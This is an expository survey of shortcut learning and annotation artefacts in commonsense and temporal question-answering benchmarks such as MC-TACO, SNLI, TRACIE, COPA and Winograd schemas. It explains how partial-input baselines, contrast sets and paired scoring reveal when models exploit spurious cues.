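# Shortcut learning in commonsense and temporal question-answering benchmarks

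## What closed-ended benchmarks measure and what a shortcut is

A closed-ended benchmark is a test in which a language model picks from supplied answers or labels instead of writing its own. Researchers use these tests to compare models on abilities such as reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and reasoning about time. The format is popular largely because it is easy to score. The number of possible answers is limited and only one or a few are correct, so a program can do the marking, as Hashimoto (2025) notes in *Lecture 12* of Stanford's course on natural language processing. However, a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. In shortcut learning, a model gets its correct answers from an accidental pattern in the test, such as a telltale word in the options, and not from the ability the test's makers wanted to measure.

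*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, a benchmark of 1,893 questions that people answer from general knowledge of how long things take and when they happen. One example from the researchers' slides is *He went to Duke University. How long did it take him to graduate?* The candidate answers, or options, are "4 years", "3.5 years", "10 days", "16 hours" and "1 century". A model has to label each option as likely or unlikely, and more than one can be likely. Here the first two are likely, and the other three are distractors, meaning wrong candidate answers.

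One way to get all five labels right is to reason about how long a degree takes. Students take several years of courses, a fast one might finish a term early, nobody finishes in ten days, and nobody lives long enough to spend a century on it. Another way is to accept every option that contains the word "years" and reject the rest, which requires no knowledge of how long anything takes. The two methods get identical marks on this question, but the second can fail if the options change. It would wrongly accept "40 years" in place of "10 days" and wrongly reject "48 months" in place of "4 years".

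### Why a random split hides artefacts

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) describes the usual way to build and use such a test. Researchers collect one large pool of items, often from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Sometimes software writes part of each item. The researchers divide the pool at random into a training set and a test set. They then take a model that has already learned to predict missing words in a very large body of text (pretraining) and train it further on one task, using examples from the training set (fine-tuning). The score is usually accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right.

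Models can score almost as well as people under this procedure. When Linzen wrote, Google's T5 averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while untrained human annotators averaged 89.8%. Linzen calls such comparisons arguably unfair, because a model may see hundreds of thousands of items from the same source before the test, while the humans rely only on their general knowledge of the language.

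The random split is meant to catch memorisation, since a model that has only stored the training items will do badly on unseen test items. It does not remove artefacts, which are patterns left by the way a dataset was made that predict the right label without the intended reasoning. If crowd workers tended to use a certain word in their wrong answers, a random split will put that pattern in the training and test sets in about the same proportion, so a model that learned it in training will score higher on the test.

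*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, treats the random draw as a cornerstone of ordinary benchmarking because every correlation that held in training reappears at test time, which makes the test score a reasonable estimate of how well the model generalises. Linzen sees this as a problem, because the model can score high by learning correlations that nobody wanted it to learn. Both are right about the statistics, but the score estimates how well the model will do on further items from the same pool, and hardly anyone cares about those. Hashimoto says that models seem to be learning the dataset and not the task.

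*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a measured case of this from medicine. A classifier diagnoses pneumonia in children using only properties of the X-ray file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, and not the image itself. When the researchers repeatedly split the training pool at random into training and test portions, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.992. On the dataset's official test split, which they had kept apart, it scored 0.496, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A researcher who had merged the two sets and split them again at random could have put the same file signatures in both training and test data, and might have reported a near-perfect diagnostic tool.

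Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits overstate performance in language tasks generally. Deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, only partly correct this, because even the hardest often understate the errors a model makes on newly collected data of the same kind. The researchers would prefer several independently collected test sets.

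### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the definition that later surveys start from. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule, meaning any way of getting from an input to an answer, that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to harder test conditions. In question answering, a shortcut is a rule such as "accept any answer given in years" that scores well on the benchmark but fails once somebody removes the accidental pattern it relies on.

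Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small neural network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. No test with the old layout can show which rule the network uses. Removing one cue doesn't test for reliance on the others, so moving the shapes can expose the position rule, but exposing the pixel rule requires changing their sizes.

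The intended rule depends on what the test's makers want. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. Water in the background is a spurious clue if the aim is to recognise the bird from its features, but the model should use it if the aim is to classify birds by habitat. The survey also distinguishes patterns that exist in the world, such as water birds being on water, from patterns that exist only because of how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature on every picture of a water bird.

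Many patterns in questions about time reflect facts about the world. Zhou and colleagues remark that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is good at associating "sunrise" with "morning" because the two words often occur together. The sun does rise in the morning, and a person answering a question about sunrise would do little more than recall that. The association becomes a shortcut only when answering the question requires other information, for instance if a sentence mentions the sunrise and the question is when a night-shift worker starts work.

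A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artefact in a dataset. A model may ignore the artefacts in a benchmark, so showing that it uses them requires a separate experiment.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items with two options each. A cue, such as a particular word, appears in 60 of the items and points to the right answer in 48 of them. A model that follows the cue and guesses on the other 40 items gets 48 right from the cue and about 20 by luck. Its accuracy is about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing on every item. If somebody rewrites the 60 items so that the cue points to the right answer only half the time, the same model gets 30 right from the cue and about 20 by luck, so its accuracy falls to about 50%.

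A different model might understand 36 of the original items and guess on the remaining 64. It would also score 68%, so we can't tell the two models apart by accuracy alone.

Training does not favour the second model. It changes a model's internal numbers in small steps, each of which lowers the error on the training items, without specifying how the model should reach its answers. Learning the one cue removes 18 expected errors in 100, whereas learning how long a degree takes helps only with the few items about degrees. Once the model follows the cue, the 48 items it already gets right cause little further change. Geirhos and colleagues make a related point about cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Networks trained with it tend to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Standard training methods are also biased towards simple functions from the start.

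*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) used two synthetic datasets in which questions are labeled by whether they have a shortcut solution. The models learned the shortcut questions earlier than the challenging ones, and a high share of shortcut questions in the training set hindered them from learning more sophisticated skills later.

Models probably don't learn shortcuts only because they are easier to learn. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended rule, and they also tend towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Commonsense about time seems noisy in this way, since one degree takes three years and another takes six, while a telltale word stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large datasets still contain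 systematic biases, so a bigger dataset doesn't solve the problem.

In commonsense and temporal benchmarks, the misleading patterns come mainly from the habits of the people who write the examples, the software that makes distractors, and the text used for pretraining. Linzen recounts that crowd workers who have to contradict a sentence often just insert "not", so the word predicts the label "contradiction". Software can introduce telltale errors into distractors. Zhou and colleagues warn that swapping single words can turn "he left the house" into "he walked the house", so they used a different method to make distractors about events. Word frequencies in pretraining text do not match the world, because people write about what is unusual. *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2023) gives the example that writers mention black sheep far more readily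 than they specify the colour of an ordinary one.

Researchers can now test large models on a benchmark without fine-tuning them on it. Linzen recommended this because it removes one way for a model to learn the habits of the benchmark's writers. The model can still rely on word frequencies it learned in pretraining.

### Commonsense about time and dated facts

Temporal commonsense is knowledge of how events typically relate to time. Zhou and colleagues divide it into five kinds, all illustrated in their slides by one short story. Bill went to Duke University in North Carolina. With a degree in computer science, he joined Google as a software engineer. He has attended all three NBA finals since then, and he plans to visit Duke regularly for its home games.

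| Kind | What it concerns | In Bill's story |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long an event takes | College takes about four years |
| Ordering | What usually comes before what | He joined Google after graduating |
| Typical time | When an event usually happens | People start college at about 18 |
| Frequency | How often an event recurs | The NBA finals take place every year |
| Stationarity | Whether a state lasts very long or indefinitely | Duke stays in North Carolina |

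The story doesn't state anything in the right-hand column outright, but a reader can work out that Bill is about 25, because he was 18 when he started college, which took four years, and there have been three finals since.

Temporal commonsense differs from knowledge of dated facts. In Wenzel and Jatowt's example, knowing that a presidential term lasts years and not minutes is temporal commonsense, while the name of the US president in 2009 is a fact that one either knows or looks up. Commonsense questions also have less definite answers. Most people may expect a shower to happen in the morning, but plenty of people shower at night. For this reason, MC-TACO labels answers "likely" or "unlikely" instead of "true" or "false", and a sensible person can disagree with some of the labels.

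### Tools for finding shortcuts

A partial-input test runs or trains a model with part of each item hidden, to see how much it can answer from the rest. Hiding everything in the Duke question except the five durations, for example, would make it an options-only test. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys several such experiments, in which models did quite well on inputs so incomplete that a human could do little more than guess. A high score shows that the visible part contains clues to the answer, but not that a model given the whole item relies on them. The model may not even be using a shallow method, since *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then solve it.

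Other tools change the scoring. Suppose a model accepts "4 years" for the Duke question and rejects the other four options. Four of its five labels are right, so its accuracy is 80%. F1 balances wrong inclusions against omissions and gives partial credit. The model included nothing wrong but left out one of the two likely answers, so its F1 is about 67%. Exact match gives credit for a question only if every candidate answer is labeled correctly, so the model scores zero. Wenzel and Jatowt prefer exact match where it applies, because a model that accepts "1.5 months" and rejects "6 weeks" as answers to the same question is probably matching patterns. But a model that follows the rule of accepting any answer in years would still get full exact-match credit on the Duke question.

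Detecting that rule requires changing the test item. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, usually edited so that the right answer changes. If the first sentence is edited to say that he took a two-week course at Duke, and the question is how long he needed to finish it, "4 years" becomes wrong, but the rule still accepts it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that experts write these edits. It acknowledges that failure on a contrast set shows that a model's boundary between right and wrong answers is in the wrong place, but success cannot confirm that the boundary is in the right place, since nobody can write out every nearby variant.

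Consistency is the share of groups of linked items, such as contrast sets, in which the model gets every item right. The measure is strict, so a model can score low without using a shortcut. A model that gets 80% of individual items right, with its errors scattered at random, will get all four items in a group of four right only about 41% of the time.

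## Inference without the premise, from SNLI to temporal inference datasets

Partial-input tests became well known through natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. These three cases are labelled entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a Stanford dataset with more than half a million pairs. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral because it may or may not be true.

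The label of a hypothesis depends on its premise. The sentence about three people would be a contradiction if the premise described an empty dock. A model given only hypotheses should therefore do no better than the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, which is about 34% in SNLI.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

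Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the majority baseline on six of them. The gap was largest on SNLI, where the network scored 69.0% and the baseline 34.3%. On the other four datasets, the network gave every item the most common label.

The clues in SNLI come from how crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers seem to have settled into habits that made the work quick. For a true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For one that might be true, they added a purpose or a mood. For a false one, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in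 the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues found that "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, and that 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions.

The workers probably picked up some of these habits from the instructions. These included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly tied to entailment. No single word appears in much of the dataset, though, so the classifier has to combine many small clues. Sentence length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

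Poliak and colleagues also found clues unrelated to crowd workers' vocabulary. Software had made the hypotheses in the FN+ dataset by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps left broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labeled not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labeled entailed. On another dataset, SPR, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that read the premises (80.6%). Many SPR hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise says, such as the claim that an expert is sentient (true) or that a campaign is (false). A model that has learned such facts has learned something about the world, which makes the high score harder to call a fault. The same difficulty arises with inferences about time, because people know roughly how long most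 things take.

### Event order and duration as inference

In *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020) built five NLI datasets about time, with more than a million pairs, without asking anyone to write hypotheses. They took four existing text collections in which annotators had marked the order or duration of events, and used software to turn the annotations into sentences.

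For the premise "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left", the annotations place the start of the waiting before the start of the leaving. The software has eight templates for the order of events, such as "X started before Y started". It turns the verbs into nouns and produces "The waiting started before the leaving started", which follows from the premise. Swapping X and Y gives a hypothesis that does not follow.

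For durations, the software writes hypotheses using the units one step below and one step above the annotated unit. An event labeled "minutes" yields two true hypotheses, that it lasted "longer than a second" and "shorter than an hour", and two false ones, that it lasted "shorter than a second" and "longer than an hour".

The templates leak labels even though nobody's writing habits can affect these sentences. The construction rule for the training set pairs "shorter than an hour" only with events labeled "minutes", where it is true, or "days", where it is false. If "minutes" is more common than "days", a model that always answers yes to "shorter than an hour" and no to "longer than an hour" will usually be right. About 28% of the training events are labeled "minutes", and Vashishtha and colleagues suspect that this causes the skew in the templates. Giving each template its most common training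 label, regardless of the event, scores 80.2% on the test set.

The order templates can also favor one label. "X started before Y ended" is true under ten of the twelve distinct relations in the TempEval3 collection, because it is false only when X comes entirely after Y. "X ended before Y started" is true under only one. How much a model gains from this imbalance depends on how common each relation is.

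The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, after training with and without the premises.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS-Time, duration | 50.0% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| UDS-Time, order | 54.5% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| TempEval3, order | 54.6% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| TimeBank-Dense, order | 50.5% | 68.8% | 94.6% |
| RED, order | 52.5% | 52.5% | 80.6% |

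On durations, the premise adds only three points. Most of the gain from 50% to 91.5% comes from template skew, which is an artefact. The last 11 points come from the rest of the hypothesis, probably from the event itself, and may well reflect knowledge of how long such events last. A temporal commonsense test should reward that knowledge, although using it isn't inference from a premise. The order datasets depend more on their premises, except for TempEval3, where RoBERTa did worse with the premise than without it and scored exactly at the majority baseline.

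Some premises also give the answer away. "And then" states the order of the waiting and the leaving, so a model needs no knowledge of either. Another premise reads "The greeter said there was about 15 mins waiting," and its hypothesis is that the saying took less than an hour. A model that matched "15 mins" with "shorter than an hour" would get this right, even though the 15 minutes are the length of the wait. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this kind of matching because it hides the premise.

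### TRACIE and events that the story leaves out

TRACIE, from some of the researchers behind MC-TACO, asks about events that the text never mentions, so the answers aren't stated. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision*, had annotators read very short stories and write down things that must have happened in them. In one story, Tom gets braces and later has them removed. The story doesn't mention food, but it supports the hypothesis that he starts avoiding foods he can't eat with braces before the braces come off. Each hypothesis compares the start or end of an unstated event with the start of a stated one, and the researchers made false hypotheses by swapping "before" and "after".

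Swapping did not balance the labels within each wording. In the training set, 70% of the hypotheses of the form "X ends after Y" were true, probably because an event that matters to a story tends to last beyond the start of whatever it is compared with. Always giving each wording its most common label scores 64.1%. Zhou and colleagues therefore made a second training set by deleting items at random until half the hypotheses with each wording were true. Training on this set instead lowered the accuracy of T5-large, a mid-sized version of Google's T5, from 75.4% to 67.9%. An older kind of network, not pretrained on large amounts of text, fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. Part of the drop may come from having fewer training items.

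The researchers' own system, SymTime, lost only 1.7 points and reached 78.9%. It estimates the unstated event's start time minus the stated event's start time, then adds the unstated event's estimated duration. If the sum is negative, the unstated event ends before the stated one starts. Suppose the unstated event is lunch, which starts six hours before dinner and lasts one hour. The sum is −6 + 1 = −5, so lunch ends before dinner starts. The system learned typical gaps between start times and typical durations from patterns in large amounts of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia sentences containing "before" and "after".

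With the stories removed and the balanced training set, T5-large scored 52.6% and SymTime 75.3%. SymTime's score looks more like commonsense than a shortcut, although 75% would suggest a flawed dataset in most partial-input tests. Some hypotheses require only everyday knowledge, such as that lunch comes before dinner. The researchers estimate that an expert could settle 65% of the hypotheses without the story and would have to guess on the rest, for an expected score of 65 + 35/2 = 82.5%. However, restoring the story raises SymTime's score by less than four points, so the system seems to get little from the items that do require reading.

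Zhou and colleagues also report exact match, the share of stories for which a system labels every hypothesis correctly. SymTime gets 32.0% with the original training set and T5-large gets 22.6%. Always giving the most common label for each wording gets 18.1%, so stricter scoring lowers this rule's score without removing the advantage of guessing from the wording. T5-large beats the rule by 11 points on single hypotheses but by only 4.5 points on whole stories.

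Hosokawa and colleagues introduced TNLI in 2023. The task is to decide whether a statement still holds after a later one. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) describes the earlier statement as the hypothesis and the follow-up as the premise, and gives the labels as supported, invalidated and unknown. If somebody posts "I'm waiting for the bus" and then "Finally at my desk", the follow-up invalidates the first post. Either sentence alone could reveal the label. A statement about where somebody lives will probably still hold after most follow-ups, and words like "finally" may signal that something has ended. A partial-input test of TNLI would therefore have to hide each sentence in turn.

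### What a partial-input score proves

Gururangan and colleagues took their results as evidence that NLI models rely heavily on artefacts. They divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had not. The best of three full models got 93.4% of the easy items right but only 72.7% of the hard ones. The gap is large, but a model that used the same clues as fastText would get nearly all the hard items wrong, so most of the 72.7% must come from something else.

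Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They picked items that a model could label from the hypothesis alone or from a simple count of words, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking the ox through a green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment. A model that labeled all the original items correctly by ignoring the premise would get all the rewritten ones wrong.

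RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with its artefacts, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes. The title's "they don't" is still too strong. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa was right on only 21 of 50 items (42%). Across all six changes it averaged about 73%, compared with 91% on the normal test set. The odd scenes in the new premises may explain some of that drop, but Srikanth and Rudinger themselves think artefacts overrode the premise in some cases. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems right.

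*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the question to more tasks and datasets and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on partial-input clues, depending on the task and the data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa uninformative premises. Its accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy SNLI hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than chance. This shows what RoBERTa relies on when the premise doesn't help, but it might behave differently when the premise contains the answer.

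Srikanth and Rudinger kept the clue and changed the right answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does the reverse. It examines models used to find the error in a record of an AI agent's work, and moves a clue while leaving the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue.

Similar scores with and without the premise don't prove that a model ignores it. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool existing models. RoBERTa trained on this data scored 43.3% in the second round with premises and 42.6% without. The model with premises also scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so it had clearly learned to use them, but the new items were too hard for it.

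Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain artefacts even if a hypothesis-only model scores poorly on it. They copied every SNLI item three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model that sees the premise can read off the answer. A premise-only model would reveal this artefact, so they also split the answer into two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. For example, A in the premise means entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F and neutral when it contains D. Both A and B occur with all three labels, so neither reveals the answer alone.

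SNLI has a milder version of this problem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. For example, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once the extra word was "camera". In the most similar training items, children were smiling at cameras. That makes contradiction a reasonable guess, but the classifier did not infer it from what the premise says about the boy.

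### Hypothesis-only tests since 2025

Language models now write many datasets, and their text turns out to contain stronger label cues than crowd workers' text. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. BERT classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on human-written SNLI. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60% on each of the machine-written sets. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" to contradict a premise more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. The example in the instructions again influenced the wording. "Someone" appears in the example of a neutral hypothesis, and all 4,092 uses counted in Llama 2's training set were in neutral hypotheses.

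Newer datasets are designed to prevent this. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write items about Southeast Asian cultures under rules against simple negation, hedging words and large differences in length. They then discarded or rewrote items that either of two simpler systems could label correctly. About 2% of the candidates passed on the first attempt. Gemma 3, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 77 to 87 on the finished items and 21 to 28 without the premises. The researchers point out that the scores without premises are below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts.

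That conclusion goes too far. The researchers prompted Gemma without training it on the dataset, so it could not learn the dataset's patterns as the 2018 classifiers had done in training. The low F1 is also not very informative. A model that always answered "neutral" on three equally common labels would be right a third of the time, but its average F1 would be only about 17. Two crude rules in the same study do much better than Gemma does without premises. Ranking hypotheses by how many words they share with the premise gets an F1 of 54 on the normal items. That rule needs the premise, so a hypothesis-only test would miss it, as Feng and colleagues warned. Ranking hypotheses by length gets 54 on the hard items, compared with 39 on the normal ones. The researchers attribute this to the high share of entailments that the rewriting produced among the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues had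 cautioned in 2018 that filtering out easy items can create new artefacts.

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) also treats a large drop in performance without the premise as proof that its dataset has no hypothesis-only artefacts. But the models were trained on a different dataset, so the test could only detect artefacts that the two datasets share.

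## COPA and Winograd schemas, scored one question at a time and in pairs

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests whether a model can pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. One of its 1,000 items has the premise "The man broke his toe" and asks for the cause. The options are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". Researchers usually train a model on 500 items and test it on the other 500. A model that sees only the options, and not the premise, should do no better than guessing, because either option could be the cause of some event.

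In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on the options alone, and it scored 59.6%. They traced this score to individual words that were more common in either the right options or the wrong ones.

### Coverage and productivity

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measure how useful such a word, or cue, is. They start by counting the items in which it appears in exactly one of the two options, because a word in both options or in neither can't help anyone choose. They call this count the cue's applicability. In a test with n items:

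coverage = applicability ÷ n

productivity = (applicable items in which the option with the cue is right) ÷ applicability

Suppose a test has ten items. The word "was" appears in both options of two items, in neither option of four, and in exactly one option of the remaining four. In three of those four, the option with "was" is right. The coverage is 4/10, or 40%, and the productivity is 3/4, or 75%. A model that picks the option with "was" where it can, and guesses on the other six items, will get about 3 + 3 = 6 items right. In general, following one cue in a two-option test gives an expected score of:

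coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) ÷ 2

If the productivity is below 50%, the cue appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The model should then pick the option without the cue, and the formula should use 1 − productivity instead of productivity.

The table shows the five words with the highest coverage in COPA's training half. The last column follows from the formula.

| Word | Applicability | Coverage | Productivity | Score from this word alone |
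|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 21.2% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 16.4% | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 11.0% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 9.4% | 55.3% | 50.5% |

No single one of these words raises accuracy by as much as two points, so RoBERTa's 59.6% probably comes from a combination of many weak cues, or from patterns larger than a word. Some of the imbalances may also be due to chance. The option with "a" was correct in 61 of 106 items, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about 7% of the time.

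Niven and Kao developed the measures for a test with a much stronger cue. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker chooses which of two assumptions connects them. For the claim that you should take an umbrella because it is raining, the right assumption is that getting wet is bad, and the wrong one is that it is good. Across the dataset, the word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, so choosing by that word alone would score 57%. BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Given only the assumptions, its best run reached 71%.

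Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of each item, negating the claim so that the other assumption became correct. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so every cue in the assumptions had a productivity of exactly 50%. BERT's best run fell to 53%. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the 71%, because BERT received the whole argument and still failed when the right answer changed.

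### Training on mirrored items

Kavumba and colleagues made a similar change to COPA's training half. For the premise "The woman hummed to herself", the more likely cause is "She was in a good mood" and the other option is "She was nervous". The mirrored item keeps both options but changes the premise to "The woman trembled", which makes "She was nervous" the more likely cause. Five fluent English speakers wrote 500 such premises, and the resulting items form Balanced COPA together with the 500 originals. Crowd workers correctly answered all 100 sampled original items and 97 of 100 sampled from the balanced set, so the new items are only slightly harder for people.

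The test half was unchanged, so its cues still pointed to the right answers, but a model trained on Balanced COPA could not learn those cues from the options. The researchers also divided the test half into 190 easy items, which the options-only RoBERTa had answered correctly in all three training runs, and 310 hard ones. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | All |
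|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | COPA, 500 items | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA, 500 items | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | COPA, 500 items | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA, 500 items | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT scored seven to nine points lower on the easy items after balanced training, which is fairly good evidence that it had been using the cues. Its gain on the hard items is no larger than the variation between training runs, so it may not be real.

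The gap between easy and hard items is weaker evidence. One older method picks the option whose words most often occur near the premise's words in ordinary text. It never trained on COPA, so it couldn't have learned the cues from it, but it scored 75.3% on the easy items and 69.0% on the hard ones. Some easy items therefore seem to be easier for other reasons. RoBERTa's gap after ordinary training was also 6.3 points. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on the cues. The model may have used them a little, since its gap closed after training on all of Balanced COPA.

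Unlike BERT on Niven and Kao's mirrored test, neither model dropped to chance. Kavumba and colleagues suggest this is because word associations can largely solve COPA. The older method, which uses only those associations, got 71.4% overall. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) later shuffled the words within each option, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%. The researchers took this as a sign of superficial cues that link the premise to the answer. But a person could also connect a broken toe with the jumbled words "foot hammer his dropped". The result shows that COPA questions can often be answered without word order, which is a weakness in the test whether or not the model is taking a shortcut.

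### Scoring twin sentences together

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences, called twins, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Hector Levesque and two colleagues published the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) in 2012. Experts wrote its 273 questions so that statistics about which words occur together would not help. Such statistics should not help with the trophy example because both trophies and suitcases can be large or small.

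A schema can easily fall short of this. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a collection written by students: "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators." A model can choose the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. In the twin sentence, which ends "because they are meaty", the answer is the zebras. That association doesn't help there, and "meaty" might even point to the lions, since people often write about lions eating meat. A model that answers "lions" both times gets half the credit if each sentence is scored separately.

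Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, propose giving each group of linked items the score of its worst item. Twins then earn a point only if both answers are right, so the model that always answers "lions" scores zero. Random guessing gets 50% of single items right and, if the two guesses are independent, 25% of pairs (1/2 × 1/2). A model that guesses but always gives both twins the same answer will get no pairs right, while one that guesses but always gives them different answers will get half of them.

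The researchers also ran two partial-input tests. One removed the two nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The table shows results for RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar problems.

| Input | WSC, per item | WSC, per pair | WinoGrande, per item | WinoGrande, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
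| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues read the partial-input scores as signs of many artefacts in WSC and far fewer in WinoGrande. They expected people to be unable to solve the partial sentences. That seems doubtful for the version without nouns, since a person given the same choices as the model, "trophy" and "suitcase", could probably rebuild the sentence. The version that keeps only the part containing the pronoun is more convincing evidence. One WSC item says that Sam broke both ankles and is walking with crutches, but "they should be unnecessary" in a month or so. Crutches are much more likely than ankles to be unnecessary, and RoBERTa got both twins right from the partial sentences. Scoring in pairs doesn't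 catch a shortcut that works on both twins, as the researchers acknowledge.

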